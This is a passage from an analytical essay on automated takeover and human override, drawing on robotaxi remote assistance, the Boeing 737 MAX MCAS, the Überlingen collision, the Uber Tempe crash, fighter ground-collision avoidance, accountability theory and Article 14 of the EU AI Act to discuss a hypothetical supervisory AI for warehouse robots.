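Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting when it needs help. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over without first requesting remote assistance, dragging her about 6 metres. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver.

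No single fallback state would have suited both the Cruise crash and San Francisco's power cut. In the power cut, the cars stayed where they were and waited for a human response, when it would usually have been better to move. The Cruise car carried out a manoeuvre that is normally sensible after a crash, but in this case the only safe thing to do was to stay still.

Waiting for a person's approval before moving after a collision can be unsafe, because a car stopped in fast traffic may be hit again. Waymo's letter says that collision alerts are designed to reach its staff in about a tenth of a second, but that the car is designed to pull over with or without their confirmation. The safety of this policy depends on how well the car can tell whether somebody is underneath it. A compromise would be to require confirmation whenever a pedestrian might have been involved. This would usually add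 a few seconds, but when staff have a backlog, an injured person might wait much longer for the car to be allowed to move off them.

In a less dramatic example, NHTSA warned in a 2026 recall notice that Waymo's software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. A car that does this has presumably not detected any reason to ask for help. A person watching its cameras might notice the cones, but 70 people can't watch 3,000 cars. A supervisory AI could compare every car's position with a list of road closures, but it would need the authority to stop or divert a car that had not asked for help.

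### Orders from outside the company

City officials and regulators may also want a fleet to stop, but their power to stop one varies. During the San Francisco outage, the mayor called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road. The company complied, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The city had no direct means of moving the cars.

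The Robot Report writes that by late 2025 the Austin school district had recorded 19 illegal passes of its buses by Waymo cars that school year, including five after the company had assured the district of a fix. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its recent software changes were sufficient. The wrong answer about the school bus came about five weeks later.

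Perhaps the company could not have foreseen that mistake, since it involved a remote agent as well as the software. But the company was judging whether its cars were safe enough to continue when it would lose business if they stopped. A warehouse manager deciding whether an AI may keep running during a delivery rush would have a similar conflict of interest.

California has since given officials more formal powers. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules the DMV adopted in April, some of which take effect in stages. Local emergency officials may declare an area off limits, and a company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and give emergency crews access to a manual override, which lets a person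 at the scene take control from the machine.

These powers control where a fleet may go, but the company's systems still have to carry out the order. In a repeat of the power cut, an order to leave an area would free a car waiting for an answer at a dark intersection only if the order also let the car proceed without the answer or moved its request to the front of the queue.

The state used a stronger power on 11 November 2026, when the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" after the cars repeatedly entered construction zones. A widely shared video had also shown a Waymo car trying to get past a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway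 operations across its markets* (2026) notes that the cars may still use ordinary streets.

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem itself. It paused freeway rides in May after several cars drove into closed sections, then began to restore them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). The company decided both when to stop and when its cars were ready to return. In November the regulator ordered the stop, and Waymo ended freeway rides in every market, although the order applied only to California.

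### The missing counts

None of the seven companies told Markey's office how often its cars get help. Waymo argues in its letter that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software performs, because its cars request help even when they could proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. It also says that requests per mile have fallen. The argument has some merit, since a cautious car that requests help too often may be safer than one that seldom does. The Cruise car, for example, would have scored very well on a count of requests.

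But that is a reason to publish more detailed counts. Useful counts would separate requests that the car resolved alone from answers that changed what it did, and would include refusals, answers that later proved wrong, and the longest waits. The average wait can be a few seconds even if some cars waited many minutes one evening.

The volume of requests matters because the same error rate produces more wrong answers when agents answer more often. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week. If agents gave one answer every 100 miles and got one in 1,000 wrong, there would be 40 wrong answers a week. At one answer every 10,000 miles, there would be one about every two and a half weeks. How many were dangerous would depend on the questions, so the counts would also need to separate questions about school buses from questions about whether a passenger had left the car dirty.

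Some of the available figures are hard to interpret. Motional reports in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that the cars have improved at passing such obstacles, but the share could also have fallen because other interactions increased. Motional also says that remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss on its service, but the strength of that record is hard to judge without the number of interactions.

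In the letter that opened the inquiry, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly said in 2021 that they had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements (times the driving system was switched off) in more than 600,000 miles during 2020. The two figures may count different events, so regulators have good reason to define an intervention before they ask companies to report it.

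Outsiders learned of the wrong answer in Austin largely because the school bus had cameras that record passing vehicles. A similar mistake at an ordinary junction might have left no record outside the company. Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance and, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), is preparing a bill with reporting requirements. California's new rules already require companies to report immobilised cars, system failures and hard braking. Those categories would cover most of what happened in San Francisco, but they might miss the Austin case, in which the car requested assistance, received a wrong answer and drove on without crashing or breaking down.

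## Aircraft and test-car cases: accidents and rescues

Outsiders rarely see a robotaxi company's records, but after a serious crash, official investigators can often work out who was commanding a machine at each second, and they publish their findings. We can therefore compare very different cases by asking who could take control and on what evidence, whether anyone could reverse the takeover, and whether the people involved knew the rule.

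| Case | Who could take control | Evidence for acting | Could anyone reverse it? | Did people know the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | Software, from the pilots | One sensor | Briefly, but the software acted again | Not in the first crash |
| Überlingen collision, 2002 | Pilots kept the controls but got two opposite orders | Ground radar; signals between aircraft | Yes, within seconds | Manuals conflicted |
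| Uber test car, 2018 | Safety driver, from software | Her own view of the road | No takeover came in time | Yes |
| Ground-collision avoidance in F-16 fighters | Software, from the pilot | Flight path and terrain map | Yes | Yes |
| Autoland rescue, 2025 | Software, from the pilots | Thin air in the cabin | Yes, but they chose not to | Apparently |

In most of these cases, control passes between a person and a machine. The Uber case comes closest to an AI overriding a robot, because the car's manufacturer had fitted a braking system that could have taken control from Uber's software.

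### A faulty sensor and a command that kept returning

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handles when its nose is high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report for the US aviation regulator, describes MCAS as part of a system that improves handling at certain speeds and angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

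MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It acted when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were retracted and the angle of attack seemed too high, turning the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds.

The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side and two flight control computers, which take turns. According to Code7700, a pilot's website, each computer had access to the other's data, but the design did not let it use that data. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 gave a reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS therefore responded to an ordinary climb out of Jakarta as if the aircraft were about to stall.

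The pilots could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which move the stabiliser back. But this overrode only one movement of the stabiliser, because MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still too high.

MCAS's repeated activation matters because small shortfalls in the pilot's corrections add up. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses only 2, the stabiliser is half a degree out of place after the first round and 2.5 degrees after the fifth. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, whose shorter corrections did not fully reverse its movements.

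Pulling back on the control column, which interrupts automatic trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. To stop it permanently, the pilots had to flip two cut-out switches between their seats, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and then turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had done this and landed safely. Extending the flaps would also have disabled MCAS, but a crew that did not know MCAS existed had no reason to try it.

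KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's accident investigators, calls MCAS an "undisclosed" system and identifies the faulty sensor as its only source of data. According to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019), the investigators also told victims' families that the aircraft's designers had made incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond to malfunctions, and that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for pilots to respond properly. The safety of the design depended on pilots overriding MCAS when it malfunctioned, but nobody had told them about the system.

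Boeing and the regulator reminded pilots about the cut-out switches, but this did not prevent a second crash. On 10 March 2019, MCAS again triggered on false data, this time on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the hand wheel too hard to turn. They apparently reconnected the electric motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. According to Transport Topics' *FAA Spells Out Design Changes Needed in Grounded Boeing Jet*, the two crashes killed 346 people, and a warning light for pilots had not been working on either aircraft.

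In the redesign that Boeing describes, MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree and acts only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can always overcome its push with the control column. These changes separately address the takeover's weak evidence, repetition and strength, so if one safeguard fails, the others may still prevent a crash. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, the regulator also required a test of the sensors on each aircraft before it returned to service. Airlines had to train pilots in simulators to handle MCAS failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020). The aircraft had been out of service for 20 months when the regulator cleared it (Fehrm, 2020, *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*).

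The redesigned MCAS does nothing when two sensors disagree, because the software cannot determine which is right. That is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A warehouse AI could follow the same rule if robot 47 were merely drifting off its route, but doing nothing would be a poor choice if the robot might be heading for a person. In that case, the AI would need a third source of evidence or a response that is safe whichever sensor is wrong, such as stopping the robot.

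The limit of one activation carries over more easily. If someone reverses the AI's takeover of robot 47, the AI should need new evidence before it tries again. That person may know more than the AI and was not convinced by the reading that triggered the first takeover.

### Two orders for one aircraft

Late on 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 carrying 60 passengers were approaching each other at right angles over southern Germany, both at about 36,000 feet. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs what followed.

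Both aircraft carried TCAS, a device that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether they will pass too close. It first warns the crew of traffic. At high altitude, if the danger remains about 35 seconds before the closest approach, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken order to climb or descend. The two devices coordinate, so one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. TCAS does not move the controls, so the pilots had to choose which orders to follow.

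The other source of orders was an air traffic controller in Zurich. The only other controller on the night shift was resting, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The controller on duty was working at two screens on two radio frequencies and busy with a delayed Airbus. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision alert and his direct phone lines to other control centres. A controller in Karlsruhe got an alert about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone.

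| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | Flies level |
| 36 | Crew begins to descend; TCAS issues an order to climb | TCAS issues an order to descend, and the pilot obeys |
| 29 | Controller repeats his order; crew confirms it | Descends |
| 22 | Descends | TCAS issues an order to descend faster |
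| 13 | Descends | Crew reports a "TCAS descent"; controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS issues an order to climb faster | Descends |
| 0 | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight had pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the captain had replied that the controller was guiding them down.

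The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed only TCAS or only the controller. TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Under the controller's orders alone, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, judging by the altitude of the collision.

The Tupolev's captain had some reason to follow the controller rather than TCAS. The controller had given his order first and mentioned the conflicting traffic, and the crew had already begun to descend. He then repeated the order, which seemed to confirm it, but he did not know that TCAS had ordered a climb. TCAS had no automatic link to the ground, and the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their own advisory, partly because the radio frequency was busy. The controller also said the Boeing was to the Tupolev's right when it was to the left, so the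 captain was probably searching the wrong part of the sky.

TCAS could reverse its orders if a crew flew the wrong way, but only if, among other conditions, one aircraft had already passed through the other's height by more than 100 feet. The two aircraft were descending at almost the same rate and stayed too close in height to meet that condition. Without it, TCAS might have kept reversing its orders, and crews might have stopped trusting it. According to *Follow the TCAS RA*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, a later version of the software addresses problems with reversals.

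The written rules conflicted on whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. One procedure of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict, while its training guidance was to follow TCAS over a controller. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual listed the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision, but elsewhere prohibited manoeuvring against TCAS. The BFU counts these contradictions among the underlying causes.

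Two months after the collision, ICAO (2002) sent member states an urgent letter repeating the training guidance that pilots should follow TCAS if its orders conflict with the controller's. The amended procedure in ICAO (2003) made this explicit, though warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground still take precedence over TCAS. The version now in British law, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, also covers the controller. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller becomes responsible again for keeping that aircraft apart from others only after acknowledging that it is back on its cleared course or returning to it.

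The BFU argues that TCAS should have priority because pilots at night have no better basis for a decision. The aircraft were closing at about 365 metres per second, and neither crew could have judged the other aircraft's height by eye until the last few seconds. Inagaki and Sheridan reached a similar conclusion by modelling emergencies that leave a human too little time to respond. The aviation rule is a compromise in which TCAS chooses the manoeuvre but the pilot flies it and may refuse if it would endanger the aircraft.

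That last human step is a weak point. In *What's Going On Up There?*, a study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, Drozdowski and Michalski examined radar data covering nine million flight hours. Pilots followed only 38% of advisories and ignored or flew against 58%, despite the clear rule. The controllers' federation IFATCA puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%.

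These figures probably overstate the danger. Many advisories occur when aircraft are already safely separated, and some end before a pilot's response would register on radar. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after an advisory, although pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. Eurocontrol acknowledges that its study was "not well placed" to determine whether the errors made flying less safe, FlightGlobal reports. One response to poor compliance is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* promotes a function that does this.

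Robots are more likely than pilots to obey a ranking of commands, but someone has to write it first. Suppose robots 47 and 12 agree by radio to pass each other on the left, just as the supervisory AI orders robot 47 to the right. The robots need a rule for which command takes priority, and the AI must be told automatically about their agreement so that it does not repeat its order. The BFU recommended a similar automatic link from TCAS to controllers.

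### A test car that nobody stopped

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that three safeguards could each have slowed the car: Uber's software, the Volvo's own emergency brakes and the safety driver.

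Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It changed its classification of her several times, first calling her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle. Each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so the software kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, even as she walked into the car's path. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

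The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then began a one-second pause, which Uber called action suppression, during which it did not brake while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. Uber had added the pause because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. That was a reasonable worry on a public road, but the car did not alert the driver when the pause began, and one second is very little time for a person who is looking elsewhere.

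After the pause, the software could brake hard only if this would avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of these choices. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from impact and travelling at 43 mph. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Uber's software limited braking to about 0.71 g and restricted how quickly it could build up.

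| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| No pause, and the hardest braking within Uber's limits | 35 mph |
| Full braking after a 0.2-second delay | 14 mph |

Removing the pause alone would have made little difference, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and the build-up took most of the remaining time. Braking at full strength would have made the collision much less violent, and Herzberg might have had time to get clear. The car could have stopped in time if it had started braking 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres away. That would have required less than 0.3 g, which is firm but ordinary braking.

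Volvo had equipped the car with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off whenever its own computer was driving. With them on, a simpler machine could have taken control from a complex one, much as a monitor does in the runtime assurance designs for industrial machines. The NTSB found that Uber had removed this safety layer without replacing all its functions.

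Two braking systems also need less coordination than the two sources of orders at Überlingen. An aircraft cannot climb and descend at once, but a car can follow the stronger of two braking commands. The remaining problem is that a second system adds its own false alarms.

Uber's rules gave the safety driver clear authority to take over at any moment and required her to keep her hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake. But she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked only afterwards. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

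The agency named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised the arrangement that relied on her. People tend to stop watching a machine closely when it rarely fails, an effect known as automation complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the video it recorded of its drivers. The driver's ability to take over had become the main protection in an emergency, but Uber had no effective way to tell whether she was ready to do so.

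After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, monitored drivers' attention and made Volvo's systems available while the computer was driving. It also let its own software brake hard to reduce the force of a collision. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is encouraging, but engineers can usually design software to avoid a crash once they know how it happened, so performance on unfamiliar hazards would be a stronger test.

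### Takeovers that saved the crew

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, or concentrate on a target and fail to notice the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of an F-16 in such cases. Defence Blog explains that it works in the background and needs no action from the pilot, who can override it.

The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

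A simplified calculation shows why the timing matters. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height every second. It needs a second to roll upright and then pulls up at 5 g, of which about 4 g bends its path upwards. The curve it follows has a radius of

250² ÷ (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,590 metres,

and it loses about 210 metres of height before it levels out. With the roll, the whole recovery takes about 340 metres. A system that starts slightly above that height, to leave a margin for error, can still save the aircraft.

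If the system started five seconds earlier, it would take over at about 960 metres and interrupt many dives that the pilot had under control. Waiting gives an alert pilot time to pull up, and a pilot who has not done so by the last moment probably needs help. The developers ranked doing no harm first and not impeding the pilot second, ahead of preventing crashes. That order makes sense for a system that pilots can switch off.

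Because the system takes over late, it leaves little room for error in the map or the predicted path. It cannot avoid a tower that its map does not show. A conscious pilot, who may have a good reason to fly low, can override the system with a switch on the control stick. An unconscious pilot cannot, which is a sensible limit on the veto.

Like MCAS, Auto GCAS can steer an aircraft in a direction its pilot did not choose. But it acts only when a crash seems imminent and stops when the danger has passed, and pilots know about it and can override it. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, at one point counted 10 pilots and nine aircraft saved. One of the aircraft presumably had two seats. The total may have risen since.

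A civilian rescue shows how a good veto can make up for a wrong guess. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air, a small twin-engined aircraft, suddenly lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Garmin's Autoland system took over when the cabin air became too thin, and landed the aircraft near Denver. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) reports that this was the system's first use in a real emergency.

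Thin air is a good reason to suspect that pilots have passed out, but these two had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. According to AIN (2026), they left the system engaged out of "conservative judgement". They were flying in cloud and ice over mountains, and Autoland was already bringing them down. They could have taken the aircraft back if the system had been making things worse. The trigger could therefore be set to act on suspicion, because a mistaken takeover would do little harm when the pilots were alert.

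This suggests that the evidence the warehouse AI needs for a takeover should depend partly on how easily someone else can undo it. The AI could reasonably stop robot 47 on weak suspicion if the operator can restart it with one button. It should need much stronger evidence for a takeover an operator could not reverse, such as cutting power to a robot that is lifting a load.

### What the cases leave out

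Accident reports are good evidence of how a design can fail. Flight recorders and vehicle logs show the order of events to within a second or less, and a single case can disprove an assumption that had seemed safe in theory. The Lion Air report, for example, shows that pilots may fail to use a veto they have.

The reports cannot show how often a design fails. Suppose one supervisory AI takes control 100,000 times and causes two crashes, while another takes control 1,000 times and also causes two. Investigators would write two reports about each, even though the second is 100 times as dangerous per takeover. The reports also don't show how many crashes would have happened if the AI had not intervened.

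These cases also come from a biased sample, because investigators study disasters far more closely than takeovers that go well. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the crew overrode MCAS, but their entry in the defect log was incomplete and nobody fixed the underlying fault. Few people would have heard of the override if the plane hadn't crashed the next day.

Near misses can reveal the same flaws before an accident does, if investigators report their findings in time. In January 2001, two large airliners almost collided over Japan after a controller gave an order that conflicted with TCAS and a crew flew against the TCAS advisory. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) dates the investigators' report to 12 July 2002, 11 days after the collision at Überlingen.

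Counts of rescues are biased the other way. Lockheed Martin's count covers the times its system worked, but omits flying hours, needless takeovers and crashes the system failed to prevent. It also depends on a judgement that the planes would otherwise have crashed, when some pilots might have recovered in time. A single rescue is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed in one emergency out of five would still have an 80% chance of succeeding in its first. Yet AIN reports that many in the industry took the first Autoland rescue as proof that the system works in the field.

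Eurocontrol's radar study avoids much of this bias because it covered a full year of advisories over the busiest part of Europe, whether or not anything went wrong. It could show how often pilots disobeyed TCAS, which no accident report could. A fleet operator could do the same by recording every takeover and every reversal. It would also need to check a random sample of times when the AI left a robot alone, because a log of takeovers omits those that should have happened but didn't.

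## Responsibility and the law

Even when it is clear who was commanding a machine, people may disagree about who should answer for the harm it did. The main argument for keeping takeover authority with people depends on that question. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When a machine harms someone, a person must answer for it.
2. A person can fairly answer only for harm they could have prevented.
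3. So a person must have the power to decide on takeovers, or at least to veto them.

Suppose the warehouse AI takes over robot 47 and drives it into a worker. According to this argument, someone should be accountable to the worker, but it is unfair to hold a person accountable if they could not have stopped the AI, so the warehouse should have given someone the power to stop it.

### Whether someone must answer

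Answering for an injury can mean explaining it, paying for it or taking the blame. Explaining it depends mostly on good records. Product-liability law can make a manufacturer pay for an injury caused by a defective machine even if nobody at the company could have intervened at the time, so payment does not require anyone to have held a veto. Only blame clearly depends on control, so the first premise supports a human veto mainly where blame is at stake.

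When a machine harms someone, there may be nobody to blame. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) describes a hypothetical care-home robot that helps residents stand up and adapts to their preferences. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Its developers had worked with physical therapists to make it safe, and arguably nobody was negligent. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because no person had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame.

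A human veto can close the gap only if the person holding it could have used it to protect the resident. Otherwise, that person would not have had control over the outcome and would only be someone to blame.

### What a person could have prevented

In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) give a precise version of the second premise and then criticise it. By their definition, a group is responsible for an outcome if the outcome happened, the group had a way to prevent it and knew what that way was, and no smaller part of the group meets the same test. The knowledge condition matters because a person can know that some password opens a safe without knowing which one. An operator who learns that one of 100 robots is about to hit somebody, but not which one, is in the same position.

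The condition about smaller groups helps assign responsibility when several people contributed. Suppose the operator had no time to veto the takeover of robot 47 because an engineer had set a short countdown and a manager had cut the shift to one person. If only the engineer and the manager together could have given the operator enough time, and both knew it, they are responsible as a pair and the operator is not.

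Gladyshev and colleagues object that the definition excuses too much. They describe an adviser choosing among three treatments that leave a patient with a 55%, 30% or 10% risk of death. Under the definition, the adviser would not be responsible even for choosing the worst treatment, because none is certain to save the patient. They therefore propose a standard that holds people responsible for not choosing the safest option.

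That standard can be too strict, as another of their examples shows. A self-driving car could always cut its risk of an accident to zero by parking. They therefore add a second standard, under which an agent is responsible only for increasing the existing risk. This suits a warehouse better, because the safest option there is to switch off every robot. But people must first agree on what counts as the existing risk, since a new AI might look reckless compared with last year's injury rate and careful compared with an unsupervised fleet.

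The paper develops a formal logic and does not test how courts or the public assign blame. Still, the treatment example is a good reason to revise the second premise so that people can be responsible for risks they chose, as well as for harm they had a sure way to prevent. The conclusion then no longer follows, because a manager who chose the AI's takeover rule also chose a risk, even if nobody could veto individual takeovers.

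A veto lets people stop a takeover that the AI starts, but it does not help when the AI should have taken over and did not. If the argument for a veto works, it also supports giving people the power to start takeovers.

### A veto nobody has time to use

The most serious objection to a veto is that operators can be blamed for takeovers they had no time to check. Suppose the AI announces each takeover ten seconds in advance. The operator needs three seconds to notice, five to check the robot's camera and one to press the button, so there is just enough time to veto one takeover. If six robots fail together, the operator can check one, and the other five takeovers go ahead unchecked. The log will record that the operator had a veto over all six and did not use it.

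*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest operator.

One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The automatic system shut down the reactor after workers accidentally blocked the flow of cooling water, but a relief valve stuck open and water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level from a misleading indicator, so they thought there was too much water and switched off emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted, and newspapers blamed human error. Elish points out that managers had known for weeks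 about the clogged pipe and had cut corners on valve tests.

In this case, people had real authority to take control from a machine and did so, but they lacked information. The case shows that authority alone does not give a person enough control to deserve most of the blame. An operator who overrides a supervisory AI while looking at the wrong map could make the same kind of mistake.

Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and returned control to the pilots, who stalled the aircraft. A fleet AI that handed robots to an operator only when it could no longer control them would put the operator in a similar position.

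*Behind Human Error*, by David Woods and other human-factors researchers, had earlier described a related problem, the double bind in which people are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to do what it requires. After Three Mile Island, American regulators pressed nuclear operators to follow written procedures exactly. But the procedures were incomplete, so when one did not fit the situation, operators could be at fault whether they followed it or broke it.

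One reply to this objection is that the operator sometimes deserves some of the blame. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures, and Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. The distracted safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Blaming her seems fair, but the prosecutors' decision not to charge Uber is harder to defend, since the company had removed other protections. Another reply is that Elish's cases are famous accidents chosen to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators take blame they do not deserve.

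Another reply is that the warehouse should fix the veto instead of abolishing it. It could lengthen the countdown, give each operator fewer robots or have the AI stop a robot while it waits for an answer. These are good remedies when the robot can wait, but not in an emergency that requires action before a person could respond.

A third reply is that abolishing the veto would not prevent scapegoating. If the AI makes every decision, blame may fall on the technician who last serviced the robot. To blame an operator fairly, a company should therefore have to show that the operator had enough time, accurate information and working controls in that case.

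### Answering for the rule

Alternatively, people could be responsible for the rule that governs takeovers, its limits and its testing, while the AI applies the rule case by case. Porter offers a philosophical basis for this, arguing that people who delegate a task to a machine remain responsible for what it does, even though they temporarily give up control and knowledge. Porter names two responsible groups: those who designed, limited and approved the system, and those who chose to use it in the field.

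Porter separates being responsible from deserving blame. The designers and users share responsibility for the harm, but they deserve blame only if they were negligent, failed to weigh moral values as well as the size of the risk, or imposed a risk that the system's purpose did not justify. In the care-home case, the people who approved the robot would be responsible for the resident's injury, and whether they deserved blame would depend on why they approved it and how carefully.

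This could still place too much responsibility on operators if everyone who works beside the AI counted as having delegated to it. A shift operator who had no say in whether the warehouse used the AI has not really delegated anything.

Rule-level responsibility is also more demanding than it may seem, because total harm can be predictable even when individual cases are not. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 takeovers a day, one in 10,000 is a mistake, and one mistake in 100 injures somebody. There will be a mistake about every ten days and an injury about every three years. Nobody can predict which robot will cause the injury, but whoever approves the rule knowing these figures is accepting an injury about every three years and cannot later call it a complete surprise.

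For this to work in practice, the warehouse needs three things:

- **Records.** The log should contain what the AI detected, which version of the rule it applied and how long anyone had to object. Otherwise, nobody can tell a bad rule from a good rule that the AI misapplied.
- **A named owner.** This person needs the authority to change the rule, pay for tests and refuse to launch. An owner without these powers is another moral crumple zone, only in a more senior job.
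- **The power to withdraw the AI.** The fleet must be able to stop safely or run without it. If switching off the AI would leave 100 robots blocking the fire exits, the owner will hesitate to use this power.

The arrangement works worst when the rule is applied to a case that the people who wrote it did not foresee. Suppose the rule lets the AI take over any robot that stops ten times in a minute, unless a person is standing in the aisle. Robot 47 keeps stopping because a worker has collapsed in front of it. The AI detects nobody standing, so it takes over and drives the robot forward.

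The owner should answer for that, because tests should have included people lying down. Other cases will be harder to foresee, so a sensible precaution is to let the AI only stop a robot and then ask a person whenever conditions differ from those in its tests. But an AI that does not detect the worker will not detect that anything is unusual either, so the warehouse still needs people who can stop a robot on the spot. It should not punish them for breaking the rule to do so, because that would recreate the double bind of the nuclear operators.

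Human judgement in each case does not fully solve the problem of unforeseen cases. In Austin, a remote agent's wrong answer sent a robotaxi past a school bus. Boeing 737 MAX pilots could not make good use of their power to override MCAS when nobody had told them the system existed.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in its original 2024 wording, requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

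This wording does not forbid an AI from starting a takeover or require a person to approve each one. The same article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, two people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Legislators could have required similar approval for takeovers, but did not.

On the ten-level scale of automation, Article 14 would therefore allow an AI to take over unless the operator vetoes it in time (level 6), or to take over and then report it (level 7), if the operator could reverse the takeover afterwards. Article 14 is hard to reconcile with level 10, at which the AI ignores the operator.

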